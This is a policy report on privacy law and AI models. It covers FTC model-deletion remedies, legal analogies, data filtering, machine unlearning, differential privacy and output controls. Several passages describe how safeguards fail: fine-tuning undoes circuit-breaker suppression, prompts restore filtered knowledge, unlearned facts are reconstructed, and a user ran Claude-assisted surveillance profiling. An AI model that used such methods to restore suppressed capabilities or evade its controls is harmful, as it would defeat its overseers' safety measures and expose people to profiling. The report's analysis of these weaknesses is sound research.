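In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the face recognition company Clarifai, asked the dating site OkCupid for its data. OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. According to the complaint the FTC announced on 30 March 2026, OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, with location and other information, and put no restrictions on their use. Its privacy policy had promised not to share personal information in this way. The agency also accused OkCupid and its affiliate, Match Group Americas, of concealing this for years.

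The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court, forbids the two companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, disclose or delete personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not require anyone to delete the photos or the models that Clarifai trained on them, and Clarifai is not a defendant.

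According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and on 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not disclose how long it had used the models. It had held the photos for up to 12 years, and no order would have let a court punish it for keeping a copy of the models. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Trahan called the deletion a step in the right direction but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place".

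On the day the settlement came out, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained available and that a remedy has to solve the problem. The FTC has not ruled out model deletion, but it is less inclined to order it. Its consumer protection director, Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, called privacy "often a secondary characteristic" for shoppers and described promoting American AI as a top priority. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that the agency now concentrates on false claims about AI products and has cut back on cases about what the products can do. The FTC still orders companies to delete data in some cases. In June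 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary records after a breach exposed the information of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's (2026), in *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*.

The FTC's settlement with the location broker Kochava, filed in May 2026, is a similar retreat. Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, by three former federal consumer protection officials, compares it with the X-Mode order. X-Mode may not sell, share "or otherwise use" sensitive location data in its products without consent. Kochava may not sell or share such data, but its settlement omits the words about use. Kochava could therefore infer from someone's clinic visits that they are ill, and use that conclusion to decide which advertisements or prices they see, without sharing the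 records. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) notes that Kochava must still remove identifying or sensitive details from its old location data unless people properly consented.

Even the X-Mode order left a gap. It lets the company convert sensitive location data into something that "is not Location Data". The likely purpose of this exception was to let brokers strip out risky details. But read literally, it could also let the company turn a record of Friday visits to a mosque into the label "Muslim", unless another part of the order prevents that.

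### Is destroying the model too harsh?

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data requires the model's destruction. Suppose a developer unlawfully collects a million short comments of 15 tokens each and adds them to a training set as large as Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. The comments would make up one-millionth of the data, so their proportional share of a $100 million training cost would be $100. The order would still require the developer to destroy the whole model.

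Traditional disgorgement takes only the gains that the wrongdoing caused, so it would not allow this. Wilf-Townsend does not think the FTC has abused the remedy so far, since in its cases the unlawful data was central to the product. He worries more about private lawsuits. In its copyright complaint against OpenAI, for example, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models trained on its articles. A plaintiff with a small claim could use such a threat to force a large settlement.

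He proposes that courts consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a milder remedy, such as a filter, would work. In a Jotwell review, the law professor Margot Kaminski points out that requiring courts to value the data's contribution would remove one advantage of model deletion, which is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation.

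Kaminski also reviews Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which argues that the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. One punishes a company for training a model on unlawful data, so that it doesn't profit from wrongdoing. The other works like a product recall, taking a harmful model out of use even if its developer built it lawfully. Lee thinks the FTC confused the two in its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used an outside supplier's face recognition system. The system harmed people by wrongly identifying them as shoplifters, but the FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete models derived from its own customers' images. That order would not have destroyed the faulty system if the supplier had trained it on other images.

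Lee also points out that the company with the model may not be the one that did wrong. OkCupid broke its promise to users, but Clarifai had the models, so a deletion order would not have directly affected OkCupid. Clarifai was hardly innocent, since its founder had asked for the photos, but the order could also have affected an innocent party, such as a hospital that had licensed one of the models to recognise patients.

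The argument for harsh orders rests on deterrence. Companies usually want unlawful data so that they can build something with it, and an order to delete only the data leaves them with what they built. A fine could in theory be large enough to make this unprofitable, but regulators struggle to calculate one, and a company that has paid can keep using the model. The model can also keep harming people who were never in the training data, because it can infer things about them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, complained that Google's 2019 fine for collecting children's data on YouTube would not undo the increase in value of an algorithm trained on that data.

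This argument is strongest where the FTC has no other penalty. It could not fine OkCupid for a first offence of this kind, and after *AMG* it has less power to recover unlawful profits. If the FTC also gives up model deletion, a company may risk little more than an order not to mislead people again.

But deletion is a weaker deterrent than its supporters suggest. It takes away only a model's future value, so the company keeps whatever it has already earned. A company that expects to replace a model after three years loses very little if the order comes in the fourth. The replacement may even have learned from the old model's outputs. The wording of the Cambridge Analytica order would seem to cover that replacement too, since it "originated", at least "in part", from the unlawful data. It would equally cover the replacement's replacement, and the order sets no limit on how weak the connection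 can be.

### Evidence from an illegal search

American criminal courts have had to decide when a restriction on evidence passes to what is learned from it. In 1919 federal officers raided the office of the Silverthorne Lumber Company without authority and took its papers. A judge ordered the government to return them, but it had photographed them and used what it learned to subpoena the originals. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court refused to allow this. Justice Holmes wrote that unlawfully obtained evidence "shall not be used at all", so the government could not return the papers and still use what it had learned from them. The photographs resemble an AI model that a company keeps after deleting the data the model was trained on.

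The rule that grew out of such cases, the exclusionary rule, keeps unlawfully obtained evidence, and further evidence found through it, out of a defendant's criminal trial. It has three exceptions that mark where the connection ends:

- **Independent source.** In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a Boston warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left and obtained a warrant without mentioning the entry. The Court allowed the evidence if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway and the judge who issued it had not relied on what they saw.
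- **Inevitable discovery.** In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), police unlawfully questioned a murder suspect, who led them to a child's body in Iowa. Some 200 volunteers had been searching the area and would soon have reached the place, so prosecutors could use the evidence.
- **Attenuation.** In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man without adequate grounds, discovered that there was already a warrant for his arrest, arrested him and found drugs. The Court held that the warrant had broken the link between the unlawful stop and the drugs.

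Each exception has a counterpart for models. A company could claim an independent source if it retrained the model on only the lawful data and got the same results. It could argue inevitable discovery if it had been about to license equivalent data, and attenuation if the unlawful data was one-millionth of the total. The FTC's wording includes none of these defences. Adding them would answer much of Wilf-Townsend's criticism without anyone having to price the data. The company could carry the burden of proof, as prosecutors do when they claim inevitable discovery.

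The exclusionary rule also protects only people whose own rights the search violated. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), a private investigator working with the tax authorities took a Bahamian banker's briefcase while the banker was at dinner, and agents photographed its contents. The documents led to evidence against one of the bank's customers, Jack Payner. The Court let prosecutors use that evidence because the briefcase was not Payner's. If police trained a model on one group's unlawfully seized messages and used it to identify people outside the group, those people probably could not have the resulting evidence excluded either.

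### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

Under the rules for classified information, a document's status depends on what it reveals. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, requires an official who paraphrases a secret report or restates it in a new form to classify the new document too. This is called derivative classification. But a summary of a secret report can be unclassified if it leaves out everything secret. Applied to models, this approach would restrict a model that reveals a barred fact but not one that only improved by training on it. This is close to the European test of whether anyone can extract the data.

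The executive order also covers inference. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not show and that meets the usual standard for secrecy. For example, a table of every fuel delivery to every airbase might show where an attack will start, even if each delivery is unremarkable by itself. Officials could classify the table while leaving each delivery note unclassified.

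The compilation rule has a serious limit, because the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. In January 2018 a student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria, because soldiers had recorded their runs there. The Pentagon could not classify the map or control what people inferred from it, so that August it restricted collection instead, by banning its personnel from using location features in operational areas.

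### Facts that are secret whoever works them out

Information about nuclear weapons is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts "all data" concerning their design, manufacture or use, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so the Energy Department treats it as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and lawyers call it "born secret". In 2001 the department applied this principle to parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately.

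The best-known test came in 1979, when the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written it after reading public sources, visiting weapons plants with the government's permission, and interviewing scientists and officials. The government argued that the article was restricted even if Morland had worked from public material, because he had brought together ideas that nobody had publicly connected.

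In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March 1979. American courts almost never stop a newspaper or magazine from publishing, but he concluded that wrongly ruling for Morland could contribute to nuclear war. While the appeal was pending, other people began to reconstruct the same design. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of it. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

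The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the government can constitutionally forbid people to publish what they have worked out for themselves. The episode also shows that rules covering inference work only while few people can make the inference. The lawsuit itself drew attention to the secret and encouraged others to look for it. A language model that can combine public sources for anyone who asks makes such rules even less effective.

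Inferences about personal facts are easier to regulate than inferences about bomb designs. Few strangers will try to work out whether a particular woman is pregnant, and a law can stop a retailer from inferring it without stopping anyone from publishing. Washington's health data law does this by requiring consent.

### Trade secrets and share prices

Trade-secret law takes the opposite approach. It protects a company's confidential recipe or process against theft and breach of confidence but not against rivals who work it out themselves. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly allows "reverse engineering" and "independent derivation", so a rival can buy a soft drink, analyse it and sell a copy.

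Courts have sometimes objected to how a company gathered the clues to a secret. In *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), photographers took aerial pictures of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas. Part of the plant had no roof yet, so an expert could have inferred a secret process from the photographs. The photographers had not trespassed or broken any aviation law. A federal appeals court still held that their method could be improper, because DuPont could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over a construction site.

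*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) applied similar reasoning to automated collection. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes on its website for free, and the defendants had a hacker copy millions of them with a bot. Another federal appeals court held that although each quote was public, taking so many with a bot might be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. The secret was Compulife's database, so the case concerns reconstructing data more than inferring facts about people. But it suggests that a source rule can cover the bulk collection that inference depends on, even when it doesn't restrict the inference itself.

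Trade-secret law also has a milder remedy than destruction. Courts often bar a company from selling a product for as long as honest rivals would have needed to develop it, which removes the thief's head start. A regulator could similarly suspend a model for the time its developer would have needed to collect the data lawfully. The developer would then lose roughly what it had gained, although if models become obsolete within months, even a short suspension might amount to destruction.

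Securities law is just as permissive about inference. Trading shares on important confidential information obtained through a breach of duty is generally illegal. But analysts may combine public facts with small confidential details that are unimportant on their own and trade on their conclusion, even if trading on it would have been illegal had an executive leaked it. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, a name also used for the Fourth Amendment argument about long-term tracking. The Fourth Amendment theory treats a revealing combination as a reason for more protection, while the securities theory treats the work of combining as a reason to allow it. Analysts' inferences benefit markets by making prices more accurate. A company's guess that its customer is ill has no comparable public benefit unless it leads to better care.

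One important piece of illegal information can make a trade illegal even if the rest of the research behind it was legitimate. Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon, argued that his trades rested on legitimate research, but a jury convicted him in 2011. The judge had told the jurors it was enough that the illegal information was a factor, "however small", in his decision to trade, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. This test is as strict as the FTC's "in whole or in part". But it punishes a person who knew he had inside information, while a deletion order can destroy the model of a company that did not know its data was tainted.

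### Applying these rules to personal data

A privacy law could follow the pattern of any of these rules. The table shows which of the report's three cases each resulting law would cover.

| Pattern | Type | Training on unlawful data | Inferring a barred fact from lawful data | Government purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion for unlawful data | Source | Yes | No | Only if the data was already unlawful |
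| Deletion for harmful use | Use | If the use is harmful | If the use is harmful | If the use is harmful |
| Exclusionary rule | Source | Yes, with three exceptions | No | Only if buying counts as a search |
| Classification | Information | If the model reveals the fact | Yes, for people the rule binds | Yes, for people the rule binds |
| Atomic Energy Act | Information | If the model reveals the fact | Yes | Yes |
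| Trade secrets | Source | Yes | No, unless the gathering was improper | Only if the buyer should have known of a theft |
| Securities | Source | Yes | No | Only if the seller breached a duty |

The exclusionary rule depends on how police obtained evidence, but it bans only one use of that evidence, at trial. Police may still keep what they learned and act on it in other ways. Banning one use of a valuable model is easier to justify than destroying the model, but the ban is also easier to evade.

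Harsher penalties for unlawful collection would not stop a retailer from inferring pregnancy from receipts it lawfully holds. They might push companies towards inference, since a developer that fears losing its model for using stolen medical records has a reason to use lawful shopping data instead.

For government purchases of data, classification by compilation may be the most useful pattern, because officials already apply its reasoning to government secrets. The intelligence agencies' framework for commercial data adopts part of that reasoning, since it can treat a dataset without names as sensitive. But an official who compiles a secret table from unclassified delivery notes must protect the table as a secret, whereas an agency that infers a citizen's religion from purchased records may use the result once it has followed the framework's steps.

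## Does removing data from a model stop it from inferring?

Removing a person's data from a model seldom stops the model from inferring things about that person, because it usually learned the relevant patterns from many other people's data. Removing a whole subject from the training data limits what a model can infer, but only until a user supplies the missing information.

Developers would rather remove only the offending data than delete the whole model. Filtering removes the data before training, and unlearning tries to remove its effect afterwards. Differential privacy leaves the data in but limits how much any one record can change the model.

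### Filtering before training

To filter a dataset, a developer decides what to exclude, runs software to find it, deletes the matches and trains on the rest. This is easy when the data is labeled, for example when a hospital drops the records of patients who refused consent. It is harder with web text, which has no such labels, and a training set may hold hundreds of millions of documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

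The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. A model could score 46% on their four-option test questions by always picking the longest answer, so they also used a harder version in which the models could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

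O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well.

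This weakness matters for personal data, because an inference about a stranger always depends on something in the prompt. To build a model that could not infer pregnancy from shopping, a developer would have to remove every text that links pregnancy with everyday purchases, including most advice for pregnant women. A retailer could then restore the inference by pasting a page of that advice into the prompt along with a customer's receipts.

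*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model loses less useful knowledge for the same effect. Filtering also worked better on larger models, in tests up to about 7 billion parameters. The paper still calls filtering a blunt instrument, because the classifier removes text about a subject whether or not that text teaches a dangerous skill.

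A related technique steers the unwanted knowledge into a small group of parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce two models, one that keeps the knowledge, for trusted users, and one without it, for everyone else. A hospital could then have a model that recognises illness from indirect signs, while the public version could not. This would restrict the inference by controlling who gets which model, even if all the training data was lawful.

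### Facts that survive filtering

A model can sometimes still infer a fact after every statement of it has been filtered out of the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five well-known cities, including Paris, with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between each coded place and other cities, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement in the fine-tuning data said which city a code stood for, but distances can be combined to locate it. One distance puts the place somewhere on a large circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which of the two is right.

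The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of the model, each on 25,225 statements. When asked which city a code stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time. They could also use this knowledge. When asked to pick a typical food of the hidden place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models had apparently identified the cities during training. Step-by-step reasoning would probably have helped GPT-3.5 in that comparison, but the researchers didn't allow it.

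Those models are now long out of date. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter yet for dangerous knowledge, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. Later experiments found models drawing broader conclusions from narrow data. A model trained to choose risky options could describe itself as risky, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another model that was trained to give 19th-century names for birds and began to behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century.

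In all these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on data they had made for the purpose. The results don't show that a model can recover a deleted home address from ordinary web text, where the clues are mixed with billions of irrelevant sentences. Few people leave 5,000 statements about where they live, roughly the number used for each hidden city. On the other hand, people's posts often mention nearby streets and stations, while Treutlein and colleagues left out every landmark within 2,000 km of the hidden city.

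### Unlearning by retraining

Researchers developed machine unlearning largely because the GDPR lets people demand the erasure of their data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group of more than 30 computer scientists, lawyers and policy experts, argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the term now covers two aims. One is to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's parameters. The other is to stop a model from producing certain outputs, whatever its parameters hold.

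Only retraining fully removes the data's influence on a model. The developer deletes the data from the training set, discards the model and trains a new one on what is left. The deleted data cannot have influenced the new parameters, so nobody needs to test the new model for traces of it. The developer still has to show that it found all the data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background.

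Retraining is expensive, but a developer can save money by handling many deletion requests in one run, since California normally gives a business 45 days to act on a request, or 90 with an extension. A developer can also plan for deletion from the start by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. It then has to retrain only one of the smaller models to delete a piece of data. Computer scientists call this exact unlearning too, because it carries the same guarantee as full retraining. Developers can't apply this method to a language model they have already trained as a single model, and separate small models generally perform worse than one large one.

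Even perfect removal doesn't control what the retrained model can produce. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then types in the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health. They also give a real example from copyright, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own snapshots of him.

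### Unlearning by adjusting the parameters

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead of replacing it. A common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted passages, making the model less likely to produce them. Ordinary training on other text helps preserve the model's remaining abilities. Some methods come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but researchers devised nearly all of these for simpler systems than chatbots. For language models, developers mostly rely on tests.

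The best comparison would be with a model retrained without the data, but approximate methods are meant to avoid the expense of retraining. Researchers therefore usually train small models for the purpose, or use invented facts that no model could have learned elsewhere. They ask the adjusted model about the removed material and check how well it still does on everything else. They may also use membership inference, which tests whether the model's outputs still indicate that it was trained on the removed text.

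A model can pass such tests without having lost much of what it learned. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that a refusal to answer doesn't show that the data's influence is gone, because what a model learned from the data can persist as a skill or habit. O'Brien and colleagues found evidence of this in tests of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. It suppressed the model's knowledge of dangerous biology about as well as filtering did, and unlike filtering, it also kept the model from using such information when a passage in the prompt supplied it. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid the suppression.

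Other tests ask whether a model can work out the removed fact from facts it still has. In one example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), the researchers made a model unlearn that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. They measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model is certain and rises as it hesitates:

| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after |
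|---|---|---|
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.411 | 1.205 |
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties | 0.349 | 0.726 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.132 | 0.361 |

The model remained fairly sure of the other two facts, which together imply the first, so the first row alone doesn't show that unlearning succeeded. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that two widely used benchmarks overlook this kind of reconstruction, and uses "deep unlearning" for the stricter goal of making a fact impossible to infer from what remains. Removed knowledge can also survive under an alias or in a paraphrase, which the benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) accounts for.

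Deep unlearning comes closest of these methods to an information rule, but it is hard to reconcile with other people's interests. To keep a model from inferring where a woman lives, a developer might have to make it forget where her husband lives, though he never asked for that and his address may be lawfully public. The process also has no obvious stopping point, since her employer, her children's school and her running club all point to the same town.

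Even ordinary unlearning damages knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. *DUSK* (2025) tested methods on cases where some facts appeared both in documents marked for removal and in documents meant to stay. Almost all the methods substantially reduced the models' knowledge of the shared facts, although general abilities held up much better. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most methods trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another, and that guaranteeing a model has forgotten something remains an open problem.

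### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy takes a different approach, which is to make sure that no single person's data ever matters much. Suppose two datasets, D₁ and D₂, are identical except for one person's record. A computation A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output O,

P[A(D₁) = O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D₂) = O]

Here P means probability and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the guarantee is. If ε is zero, the output is equally likely with or without the person's record, so it reveals nothing about her record but is also useless. A larger ε allows a bigger difference between the two probabilities. Since the probabilities have to overlap, the computation must involve chance, usually random noise that its designer adds.

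*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, illustrates this with a survey on illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then answers "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio is three to one, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether a person who answered "yes" uses drugs, but with enough answers the surveyor can correct for the random ones and estimate how common drug use is.

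The definition also limits what an attacker can learn about whether someone's record was used. Suppose an attacker thinks it 50% likely that a woman's record is in a medical dataset, so the odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the output of a computation with ε = 1 can multiply those odds by at most e, to 2.718 to 1. As a probability, that is

2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1) = 0.731

The attacker can therefore become at most 73% sure that she is in the data. The output could also lower the attacker's estimate, but not below 27%. With ε = 5 the guarantee is much weaker, and an attacker's estimate could rise from 10% to 94%.

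The promise weakens with each use of the records. If a company publishes two results from the same records, each with ε = 1, the combined limit is ε = 2. But further analysis of a published result cannot weaken the promise. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, call this property post-processing immunity. A developer that trains a model with differential privacy therefore doesn't have to guess which attacks people will invent later, whereas filtering and approximate unlearning offer no comparable guarantee.

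*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's final advice on how to check claims of differential privacy.

### The smoker who took no part

Suppose a study follows 100,000 smokers and finds that 15,000 of them develop lung cancer, a rate of 15%. An insurer that had assumed a 4% risk for an applicant it knew smoked now charges him more. If he was one of the 15,000 and the researchers deleted his record, the rate would fall to 14,999 out of 99,999, or 14.999%. He would pay the same premium, as he would if he had never taken part.

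Differential privacy is not meant to prevent inferences about people whose data was left out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) considers a chain smoker born after 1972, when the first Cancer Prevention Study ended. Anyone who sees him smoking can infer that his risk of lung cancer is high, but the study can't have breached his privacy, because it never had his data. On this view, an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's own data caused it. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, warned in 2006 that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but it won't be because of the person's own data.

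*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that a rule against releasing anything that changes what people believe about an individual would forbid publishing that smoking causes cancer. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) therefore argues that rules on anonymous data shouldn't count inferences from such general findings as a failure of anonymity.

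That argument is persuasive about publishing research, but it doesn't settle whether an insurer may act on the result. A use rule could still forbid that. Calling a model "private" makes the difference between publishing and use easy to miss. A differentially private model that predicts illness from shopping protects the customers whose receipts trained it from being singled out, but it can still predict illness in those customers, and in anyone else, from new receipts.

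### A language model trained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's test of the method on a whole language model with one billion parameters. At each training step, the software calculated how each passage would change the parameters and shrank any change above a fixed size. It then combined the changes from about 518,000 passages and added random noise. With so many passages in a step, the noise largely hides any one passage but not the patterns that many passages share.

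The developers did this 100,000 times. At 1,024 tokens a passage, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a training set of 13 trillion. They then gave the finished model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary model in the same family showed some. The cost in ability was large, as these percentage scores show:

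| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (ordinary training) | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's limit is ε = 2, which would let an attacker go from 50% to about 88% sure that a passage was in the training data. The limit applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted every copy separately, so the limit for a passage with seven copies is ε = 14, which on its own rules out almost nothing. The actual leakage is probably far smaller, since the tests found none, but the mathematical guarantee is weakest for people mentioned on many pages.

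Private training also makes models more likely to make false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles from their titles, then used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which predates those articles. When VaultGemma had not learned a fact, it tended to make one up.

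In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to keep ε at 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. This result probably overstates the problem for large developers, because VaultGemma learned a good deal under a stricter limit, helped by its very large batches.

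The difficulty with rare facts is partly intended to protect privacy, since a fact that appears on a single page is likely to be about one person. Patterns common to thousands of people's data survive best, and a model needs exactly those to infer things about strangers. VaultGemma would probably be worse than Gemma 3 at guessing a Reddit user's city, but only because it is a weaker model overall.

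### Which violations removal can remedy

Exact retraining is a proper remedy when a company trained a model on data obtained unlawfully, because the company stops using that data. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, it may not matter that the retrained model can still infer things about that person, provided the remaining data and the prompt are lawful.

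Removing data from a model can cost far more than the data was worth. In Wilf-Townsend's example, unlawful comments accounted for about $100 of a $100 million training run, and removing them exactly would mean paying for most of that run again. Approximate unlearning is cheaper, but regulators would have to rely on test results instead of a guarantee. It might satisfy the European legal test, which depends on how likely it is that someone could extract a person's data, but not an FTC order covering any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data. Differential privacy wouldn't satisfy the FTC order either, because the developer still used the records, however little each one affected the model.

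Removing unlawfully obtained data can reduce inference when that data was the main source of a pattern. Suppose a broker unlawfully obtained phone locations, used them to train a model to recognise visits to addiction clinics, and has no similar data. Retraining the model without those locations removes this ability along with the records. The model would regain the ability if the broker lawfully obtained similar data about other people and trained it on that.

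If every record was lawful, there is no unlawful data to remove. A customer who persuades a shop to retrain its pregnancy model without her receipts barely changes its predictions. Getting the shop to delete the receipts from its customer database helps her more, because the model can't score her without them. If it has already scored her, Bogen and colleagues note, the stored score is a new piece of data that the shop can delete like any other. But neither deletion removes the model's ability to make the inference, and it can score her again after her next few visits.

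## Can controls on outputs keep barred inferences from being used?

A developer who can't remove a model's ability to infer something can still try to control what the model gives out, and to whom. These output controls block some barred inferences, but in 2026 tests they often failed even when users asked for them directly. Whoever runs the model can also often switch the controls off.

### Who operates each control

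Refusal training is the control closest to the model. The developer gives the model examples of requests it should decline and adjusts its parameters until it usually declines them. After training, the only information the model has about a request is the text of the conversation, including any instructions from the business that deployed it.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores each request or answer and blocks any that score above a set threshold. A filter on answers may catch a home address that appears in the reply to a harmless question.

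Agents need further limits because they can open files and send messages. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes one design that gives an agent only the data its task requires, and another that screens incoming messages for manipulation and outgoing ones for private information. This screening reduced leaks without making the agent worse at its tasks.

| Control | What it works from | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
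| Refusal training | The text of one conversation | The developer |
| Filters | Requests and answers | The developer or the business deploying the model |
| Limits on tools and data | What each task requires | The business that connects the model to its files |
| Access rules | Who the user is and what they are authorised to do | The developer or the business |
| Logs and audits | Patterns across many requests | The developer or the business, sometimes with an outside auditor |
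| Contract terms | What the customer has promised | The developer, and a court if there is a dispute |

Logs can reveal misuse that no single request would show. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. A single batch might have looked like market research, but Anthropic's investigators found that the platform sorted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf into groups, including supporters and opponents of the government.

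### What developers forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new usage policies in November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company drew on surveillance misuse it had seen over the previous year.

| Practice | Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring sensitive traits | Bans inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Bans classifying people by their behaviour, traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes" |
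| Face recognition | Bans using it to track people without their consent | Bans face databases built without consent, and live identification in public places |
| Locating or unmasking people | Bans it when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation |
| Inferring emotions | Bans it except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it at work and in education, with the same exceptions |

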